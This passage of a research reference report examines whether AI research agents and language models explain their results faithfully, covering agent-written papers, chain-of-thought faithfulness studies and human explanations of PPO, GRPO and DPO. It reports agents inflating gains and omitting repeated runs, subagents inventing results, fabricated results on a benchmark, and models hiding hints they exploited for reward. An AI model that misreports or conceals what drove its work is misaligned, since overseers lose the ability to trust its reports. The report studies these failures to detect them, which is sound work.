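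These cases are unusual because the researchers could compare the write-ups with the models' reasoning during the work. That reasoning showed why Sol and Fable 5 were repeating runs and that their methods built on existing ones. The final reports left out most of this, so for these decisions they poorly explained both the models' reasons and the cause of the scores.

### A negative result explained too broadly

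An agent can also give a bad explanation of a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and processors for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both rejections.

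The reviewers' reasons included poorly chosen data, little original contribution, writing that was very hard to follow, and faulty explanation. The faulty explanation was clearest in the paper that scored 1. For that paper, the agent had to design a detector of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on. The detector was for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent tried several signals from the model's internal workings, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this step "a huge leap".

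The agent's conclusion went far beyond its evidence, which, according to its own final review, came from six hand-designed statistics. Suppose these were a random sample of all possible signals and each test was certain to recognize a useful one. Even if 39% of possible signals were useful, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none among the six. If each test had only an even chance of recognizing a useful signal, there would be the same 5% chance with 79% of signals useful (both percentages of useful signals were calculated for this reference). The actual evidence was weaker still, because the agent designed the statistics itself and tested them mainly on artificial shifts. It supported only the conclusion that these six statistics gave no advantage in the agent's tests.

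GPT-4 made a similar mistake about label smoothing in the DiscoPOP search, when it blamed the idea for the failure of one faulty version of it. The task may partly explain the agent's mistake. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, so it had a reason to claim that no detector exists when it had only failed to find one. But the agent had dropped all six approaches within the first fourteen hours and had about 110 hours left to try others.

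The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The reviewer David Africa objected to a measure that might be circular and to results that seemed to follow from choices made after the fact. He also thought the text was so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found. But the agent did correct its headline finding after a comparison with a rival method, under the same training budget, overturned it. The write-ups that Epoch AI examined lacked this kind of controlled comparison.

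Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them as contrary evidence came in. Subagents, additional model instances that the main agents delegated work to, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents had instructions to check this work and caught every case before the final draft.

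### AI reviewers and unrepaired explanations

An AI reviewer had noticed the central flaw in the TabPFN paper. It wrote in its final review that a null result over six statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. AI reviews of the personas paper also raised many of Africa's points. The automated reviewer in *The AI Scientist* came close to identifying the weakness too. It recommended rejection, criticized the lack of ablations and asked how the upscaling affected the local branch.

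The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues responded to such criticism mostly by narrowing claims and adding caveats, although only an experiment can show whether an explanation is right. They may have done this partly because the reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

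It is hard to know how far to trust the AI reviews. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. That was correct for both papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record.

### How the three faults differ between studies

The table compares the faults in the three studies.

| Study | Overstated gain | Wrong or unsupported cause | Runs left out |
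|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist* | One worse score called an improvement | Probably, but untested | No, the paper reported every run |
| Owen and Bye | Yes, by GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | Yes, mechanisms that did little | Yes, repeated runs omitted or barely mentioned |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No, but one negative result stated too broadly | Yes, in the TabPFN paper | None found |

Only Owen and Bye found that agents had left out runs that mattered, and those were near-identical repeats rather than failed attempts at different ideas. All three studies contain a doubtful explanation of a result. The studies can't establish how common each fault is, because they cover so few reports and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a view that could have affected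 how they read the logs.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in two of the studies. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with Sol, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch AI's experiment, it inflated a small gain and did not disclose how. One possible reason is that Owen and Bye asked for a technique that beat a baseline, whereas a research paper can report a negative result. The two studies also gave Sol different tools and instructions, and nobody has tested whether changing only the goal affects how honest the report is.

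According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This may help explain why the model did poorly at inventing a training method, but not why it overstated what it had achieved. Fable 5 also had trouble diagnosing causes in a separate task, in which Kirgis and colleagues had asked it to improve their agent's setup after some trial runs went badly. It gave too much weight to a single example and made broad changes that did not address the main problems.

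Some agents' reports have a more basic defect than any in the table, because the results they explain are not valid. If an experiment never took place as described, there is no real result to explain. *Into the Unknown* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the coding-agent tasks in MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better in this respect, but two papers are too few to show a trend.

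Readers can use complete logs to find invented results and missing runs, and often to correct an inflated gain. But they can't tell from the logs what caused a real gain unless the agent ran an experiment that isolates the cause. The AI Scientist's paper reported every run, but its explanation remained doubtful because none of those runs gave both branches the same input.

Agents often had enough computing resources to run such experiments. Neither of the two main agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used all of its computing resources, and Sol and Fable 5 used processor time on repeats that gave them no information about their mechanisms. Instructing them to train once more without the credited mechanism, with the same number of seeds and the same rule for choosing checkpoints, would have made better use of that time.

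## Tests of whether models report the reasons they acted on

Owen and Bye could read the models' reasoning as well as their final reports, but readers of a proposed loss usually have only the rationale. Research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, offers ways to test an explanation without a second record to compare it with. Researchers mostly do this by changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing the model's answers.

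Nearly all of these experiments use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because changes in the answers are easy to detect. Their results don't show how often a rationale for a loss is unfaithful, but researchers could adapt several of the designs to loss searches.

### Cues planted in the prompt

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the answers' positions or an answer attributed to an authority. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues systematically swayed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

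In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the younger candidate 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time. The model's explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. Averaged over both versions, the younger candidate won 52% of the time (calculated for this reference, like the other derived figures below). The qualities the explanations cited therefore roughly cancelled out, and the choice depended mostly on gender.

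### Reasoning cut short or altered

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, changing the model's reasoning instead of the prompt.

| Change to the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut it off early and ask for an answer | Depends strongly on the task |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
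| Replace it with rows of dots | No gain in accuracy over no reasoning |
| Reword it | Almost the same accuracy as the original |

On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the larger one on seven of the eight tasks. A more capable model may rely less on its reasoning because it can answer without it.

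Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can correctly describe how it reached an answer even if the reasoning didn't affect that answer. They also had no independent way to observe the process that produced the answer. Their tests can show that a model ignored its written reasoning, but they can't show that the reasoning was complete when the model did use it.

This method would suit DiscoPOP, where GPT-4 wrote each note before the code. Researchers could change a note to call for less weight on hard pairs instead of more, then have the model write the code. If the code still gave hard pairs more weight, the model would not have based it on the note.

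### Hints that reasoning models leave out

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the long chains of thought that reasoning models are trained to write reveal what influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

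Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

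DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The rate also depends heavily on the scoring method. When the hint quoted a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, counted 53.9% of cases as acknowledged, while a procedure that accepted any matching keyword counted 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that it relied on the professor's view. Likewise, a model explaining a loss may mention an earlier candidate without saying that it copied from that candidate.

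How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answers, but 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In a loss search, the best earlier candidate is a helpful hint. If models treat it the same way, they will seldom report how much they took from it.

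By a rough keyword count, models also acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that models mentioned the hint in neither place in 11.8% of 10,506 cases. A published rationale is closer to the final answer than to the reasoning, so the lower rate is more relevant here. However, Young's prompts asked the models only to select an answer, not to explain it, so leaving out the hint was not necessarily misleading.

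Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more computation when they answered also raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection applies to GPT-4's design notes, which are a few sentences long and could not have listed everything that influenced a proposal. A note that omits an influence is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than one that names the wrong influence.

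### An explanation of addition

Another approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found that the model runs several computations in parallel. One estimates the sum, another works out its last digit exactly, and the model combines the results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

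The schoolbook method correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but not how the model reached that answer. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but has to learn to do the arithmetic without such guidance. A model that proposes loss functions has also read many papers in which people justify theirs, so it could give the usual justification for a margin or a temperature regardless of what led it to the idea.

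In another example, the model had to compute the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily do. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the written ones. These individual cases don't show how often each behaviour occurs. The method also captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A prompt that contains many losses and scores would take much longer.

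A simpler test can check whether models write explanations to fit a result they already know. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models judge two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program. They kept the summaries the same but hid, revealed or swapped the labels identifying the source of each. The judges' verdicts and explanations shifted substantially with the labels. The shifts were smaller when the judges had to record evidence from the text before scoring and could not change it afterwards.

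Researchers could show a model the same loss and training curves with either a high or a low invented score. Unlike a label, a score is evidence about the loss, so the diagnosis should change somewhat. But if the model credited a feature for the high score and blamed the same feature for the low one, with equal confidence, its explanation would depend more on the score than on the code. Such behaviour would help explain how GPT-4 found reasons for improvements that had not occurred. To guard against this, a search could have the model record, before it sees the score, what it expects each component to do.

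### Influences that explanations do not mention

Turpin and colleagues tested the influence of a cue they had planted, while Matton and colleagues developed a method that can find influences nobody planted. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's age or job, then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. Using 50 responses per question, the researchers measure how much each change shifts the answers and how often the explanations cite the concept. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these two measures, so a score of 1 means the most influential concepts are also the ones cited most often.

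One question described two men helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. The options included "undetermined". The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Concept | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

The plain correlation for these three rows is −0.5. Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34, because their statistical model also uses information from other questions. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and said the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. The researchers think the mention of wealth may have triggered safety training against stereotyped answers, an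 influence the explanations didn't reveal.

GPT-3.5 scored an average of 0.75 on the social questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, the same models averaged 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. Each average covers only 30 questions, and the uncertainty is large enough that the models could easily rank differently.

In a loss search, the concepts would be parts of the prompt, such as the earlier losses, their scores and the instruction to be creative. To measure directly how accurately the model reports its own reasons, researchers could swap the scores of the hinge loss and IPO many times, count how often the next proposal contains a hinge term, and compare this with how often the model credits the scores in its rationale.

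### Predicting a model from its explanation

The tests so far are designed mainly to find failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measure how much useful information an explanation contains. If an explanation describes how a model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do in similar cases.

The researchers took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases were real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

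gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation).

If the predictors are right about 70 of 100 cases without the explanations and 79 with them, the explanations have removed 9 of 30 errors, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictors less accurate.

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%.

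Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a different model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation (%) | Gain from another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
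| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations did better than those from outside models in every family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so access to such reasoning can't explain their advantage. But explanations from outside models achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to an outside model given only the question and the answer.

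Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes between similar cases when they had no explanations. Among cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% without the explanation and 18.2% with it.

Despite the average gains, about 6% to 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, and for one Gemma model the gain was −30.4%.

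### Whether such tests suit self-explanations

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that tests which change the input are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of themselves, because such tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
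- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The variation between runs and the sensitivity to trivial edits described earlier undermine the first two. The third fails when a model ignores the input and relies on what it already knows. For example, models sometimes still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers remove every word that expresses it. Models can also refuse to answer because an edited text looks unnatural, and asking for an explanation may itself change the decision.

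Random variation and unnatural edits affect some studies more than others. Young's test is vulnerable to random variation because each model answered each question only once without a hint. A model that switched to the suggested answer by chance would count as influenced, and failing to mention the hint would count against it. Matton and colleagues reduce this problem with 50 responses per question, but they depend on rewritten questions. Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural edits by mostly using real records. They also ran two models repeatedly to measure how much the answers varied. Even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, compared with the measured 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of the first model's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of the second's.

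Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction tests, and their criticism doesn't show that explanations are useless for prediction. Their claim that models lack access to their own decision process is harder to reconcile with the advantage, though small, that Mayne and colleagues found.

### Why the model proposed a loss and why the loss works

All of these tests concern a decision the model made. In a loss search, they could show why a model chose a margin of 0.1 or a blend of two losses, but not whether that choice improves training. A model that reports its reasons perfectly may still not know whether the choice helps, because that depends on the data, the optimizer and the network.

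A model can therefore give a sincere rationale that is wrong about the cause, or invent one that is right. The hypothetical loss from the beginning of this report, whose gain came from doubling β and not from the mask, illustrates both cases. The table shows how well a reader who believed each rationale would have predicted the results of the two ablations, removing the mask and restoring β.

| Stated cause of the gain | Stated origin of the idea | Ablations predicted correctly |
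|---|---|---|
| Discarding mislabelled pairs | Robust statistics (false) | 0 of 2 |
| Doubling β | Robust statistics (false) | 2 of 2 |
| Capping the loss on badly ranked pairs | Copied from the best candidate (true) | 0 of 2 |

Only one rationale accurately stated its origin. It did not help predict the ablation results, but it would help someone judge whether the search produces new ideas.

### A prediction test for rationales

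The measure used by Mayne and colleagues could be adapted to test accuracy about the cause. Readers would predict the results of ablations instead of a model's answers. This is a proposal made for this reference, not an established method, and it would work as follows:

1. Experimenters retrain each proposed loss with several seeds and keep only those that really beat the baseline.
2. They choose the ablations for each loss before they read its rationale.
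3. A reader, who may be a person or a language model, sees the code and predicts whether each ablation will remove at least half of the gain.
4. A comparable reader makes the same predictions with the rationale as well.
5. The experimenters carry out the ablations and calculate the normalized gain.

Suppose there are 40 losses with five ablations each. If readers predict 120 of the 200 results correctly without the rationales and 140 with them, accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and the gain is 0.10/0.40 = 25% of the possible improvement. A vague rationale would barely change readers' accuracy, so it would score about zero. A specific but mistaken rationale could lower their accuracy and score below zero, even if it sounded convincing.

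The rationale might help readers only because it makes the code easier to understand. To check this, another group of readers should receive a summary that describes the code accurately but gives no reasons. If the summary helped as much as the rationale, the stated reasons would have added nothing.

Another group should receive an explanation by a different model of similar ability that has seen the same code and earlier results. Mayne and colleagues found that models had an advantage in explaining their own decisions. There is no obvious reason to expect a similar advantage here, because the model that proposed a loss has no special access to what happens in training. If its explanations still worked better, it presumably considered something about the loss that the other model missed.

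The choice of readers would affect the result. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 to 12 points for the other three. A strong reader may work out the effect of an ablation from the code alone.

Other research could supply parts of the test. A language model could draw up the list of ablations without seeing the rationale, and *AblationBench* (2025) evaluates how well models plan ablations for published papers. Forecasting models could serve as readers. A trained system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* picked the better of two research ideas with 63.6% accuracy, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides 11,488 pairs of ideas for training small models to do the same. These models would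 probably need further training to forecast the effects of single components rather than whole ideas.

Noise in the ablations would make good rationales look worse. If chance reversed one result in five, the accuracies in the example would appear as 56% and 62% instead of 60% and 70%, and the measured gain would fall from 25% to 14%. With five seeds for every ablation, every complete loss and the baseline, the test would need 1,205 training runs. If each run took half an hour on eight processors, as in DiscoPOP, the total would be about 4,800 processor-hours, not counting losses that fail the first step. Starting with control tasks such as those used by Goldie and colleagues would take less compute.

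## How well human authors explain their own loss functions

Researchers' explanations of their own loss functions are a fairer standard for language models' rationales than a perfect explanation, which makes the rationales look bad. PPO, GRPO and DPO are useful cases because other researchers later removed components of these methods or retuned the methods they were compared with. Those experiments confirmed some of the original explanations, weakened others, and sometimes led to new claims that were also overstated.

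### PPO and the stated reason for clipping

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler alternative to TRPO (trust region policy optimization). TRPO limits how far the policy may move in each update, which takes expensive calculations. PPO instead maximizes

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where r is again an action's new probability divided by its old one and A its advantage. This is the same objective as the one written with a drift function earlier.

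"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" gives a reason for each part of its clipped objective, and the explanation accurately describes the code. Clipping removes the incentive to move r, the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms ensures that the objective ignores a change in r only if the change would improve it. For example, suppose ε is 0.2, an action has an advantage of −1, and an update has mistakenly raised r to 1.5. The objective is then the unclipped value of −1.5 rather than the clipped value of −1.2, so training still pushes r back down.

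Schulman and colleagues also tested whether clipping causes the gain. Few of the model-written rationales were backed by such a test. They trained several versions of the loss on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on one task.

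This is good evidence that PPO needed some limit on policy change in that setup, but weaker evidence that it needed clipping. The best version that used a penalty instead scored 0.74, better than clipping with ε = 0.3 (0.70). The researchers also varied only the strength of the clipping or the penalty, so they didn't test whether a smaller learning rate would have made the version with neither work, as it might have.

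### Where PPO's lead over TRPO came from

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards, starts the networks from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. TRPO's code lacked these additions, so the usual comparison between the two algorithms involved many differences at once.

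The researchers therefore trained both algorithms with and without the additions. They also trained a version of PPO that could use the additions but had no clipping. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
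| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO, which includes additions that the original paper treated as details, beats standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d. PPO scores 56 points lower than TRPO when neither has the additions and 242 points higher when both do. The average of these two differences, 93 points, is a reasonable estimate of what PPO's own update rule contributed. The same calculation gives 73 points on Hopper, where standard PPO led by 470, and −68 on Humanoid, where it led by 220 (these averages were calculated for this reference). Most of PPO's lead came from the additions.

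Engstrom and colleagues write that the choice of algorithm does not seem to matter significantly once the additions are the same. Their results don't quite support this, because with the additions, the 95% confidence intervals of PPO and TRPO don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid. TRPO's large lead on Humanoid may be partly due to tuning, since they searched for the best set of additions for TRPO but gave PPO its standard set.

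They also conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. The unclipped version came close to PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but it was 13% worse on Walker2d, and again the intervals did not overlap. The researchers had tuned the learning rates for its policy, which were about five to eight times smaller than PPO's. That could explain why removing clipping ruined performance in 2017 but reduced it only modestly in 2020. Clipping may mainly protect against steps that are too large, and smaller learning rates can provide much of the same protection.

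They also found that clipping does not keep r within the range. At the start of each round of updates every r is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which can move r well past the limit. Beyond the limit the slope is zero, so clipping does not push r back. In training runs on Humanoid, the largest r regularly exceeded 1.2, although the policy as a whole changed little per update. Schulman and colleagues had made only the weaker claim that clipping removes the incentive to move r outside the range, which is still correct.

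*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the correction but leaves out some of its detail. It reports that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from the full algorithm, which doesn't fit the result on Walker2d.

### Taking GRPO apart

GRPO took its clipping from PPO. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO to see which matter. One version ignores all answers with negative advantages. Another, called RGRA, drops the clipping and the ratio r but keeps the group-relative advantages. A third is RGRA with the raw rewards in place of those advantages.

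The researchers trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the five English mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
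| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Carrino and colleagues call negative feedback essential. It was essential for the smallest model, whose answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 training steps when it was removed. Without negative feedback, the other two models lost only 1.6 and 0.3 points on average, although their rewards stagnated during training.

RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 1. If the two losses were equally good and the comparisons independent, RGRA would win at least 17 of the 26 untied comparisons about 8% of the time (calculated for this reference). The comparisons are not independent, because the paper reports only one trained model per combination of loss and starting model. RGRA's advantage came entirely from the Qwen models, since on Llama it won 4 comparisons and lost 4.

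A more basic problem with the claim that clipping is unnecessary is that readers can't tell whether the experiment tested clipping. The paper's list of settings gives neither the number of updates per batch nor the clipping range. For each token, the slope of GRPO's unclipped objective is r times the slope of RGRA's. If the program uses each batch of answers for a single update, r is exactly 1, so clipping never acts, the two losses are mathematically identical, and any difference in their scores is noise. Clipping can matter only if the program reuses the batch.

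The write-up also contains an error of the kind GPT-4 made in DiscoPOP. It reports RGRA's average on the Chinese benchmarks as 65.3% for the larger Qwen model, higher than GRPO's. But the paper's table shows 69.3% for RGRA, 65.7% for GRPO and 65.3% for the version with positive advantages only.

Other experiments contradict the conclusion about clipping. RGRA removes the ratio and the clipping together, but *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports removing each separately. Training was nearly as good without the ratio but became unstable without clipping. The paper notes that clipping does nothing when every update uses fresh answers, so its results and those of Carrino and colleagues may both be right for their own settings.

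Clipping doesn't always keep training stable. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), GRPO collapsed despite the usual clipping range of 0.2, and tighter clipping made training more stable but lowered performance. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) attributes the problem to the case that PPO deliberately leaves unclipped, in which an action with a negative advantage has become more probable. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a few such tokens can dominate an update even if they were useful steps. Clipping this case as well improved accuracy on mathematics problems. Leaving it unclipped, which Schulman and colleagues justified for PPO, may therefore be a weakness in GRPO, whose advantages are cruder.

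### Preference losses after equal tuning

Papers that introduce a preference loss usually credit its formula for any gain over DPO, but a new loss can win simply because its designers tuned it better than they tuned DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) tested a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β.

Even the usual explanation of β, that a smaller value lets the model move further from the reference model, is incomplete. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that under plain gradient descent β also scales the size of each update, so a smaller β slows training. An optimizer such as AdamW should offset much of this, but experiments that vary only β can still change more than researchers intend.

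To compare eight losses fairly, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each and compared the best results. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, so the choice among those seven hardly mattered.

On a harder task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one difference remained, between pairwise and pointwise losses. The four pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, reached 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard. The four pointwise losses, which push each answer's score up or down separately, reached 13.5% to 17.3%. A random choice of four of the eight losses would pick the four best performers about 1.4% of the time (1 in 70). Within the pairwise group, the confidence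 intervals overlap.

The study also tested ORPO's distinguishing feature, which is that it combines two stages of training, imitating good answers and learning from preferences. In its original form, ORPO scored 14.8% on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. When the researchers trained the model to imitate first and applied ORPO's preference term afterwards, the score rose to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. The preference term worked well, but combining the stages had lowered the score.

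Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest why pairwise losses do better. Raising the scores of both answers by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise one. A model trained with a pointwise loss may therefore use capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt instead of learning to rank the hard pairs. They call this a hypothesis and report further experiments to test it.

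Their finding also suggests a different explanation for the low DiscoPOP score that GPT-4 blamed on a tiny static margin. The same proposal had changed the loss from pairwise to pointwise, which now seems a much more likely cause.

In a larger comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds each, and found none significantly better than DPO on grade-school mathematics. One of the alternatives was FocalPO, whose published gains had made PADLL's weighting more plausible. In Li's comparison, it scored 2.7 points below DPO, a difference well within the noise.

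Li's experiment can't establish the conclusion that changing the loss function gains only about one point. The best alternative scored 4.1 points above DPO. A true difference would have to be almost 8 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, given five runs per loss, DPO's spread of 2.3 points and the strict threshold that 19 comparisons require (calculated for this reference). Li puts the detectable difference at 1 point. A software bug also gave 12 of the losses the same final training loss with every seed, so some of the runs may not have been independent.

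SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO in Li's study, possibly because Li used each loss's published default settings. After Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it, SimPO was among the best losses. The ranking also depended on model size, since SimPO scored about 2 points above DPO in Li's tests with 7 billion parameters. An explanation of why a loss works can therefore hold for one model and fail for a larger one.

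### Speculation presented as explanation

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue that papers often present untested ideas as if they were established. Their main example is batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. The paper that introduced it credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift", but never defined the term precisely enough for anyone to check the claim. A later paper still called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train, while other research suggested that the explanation was wrong.

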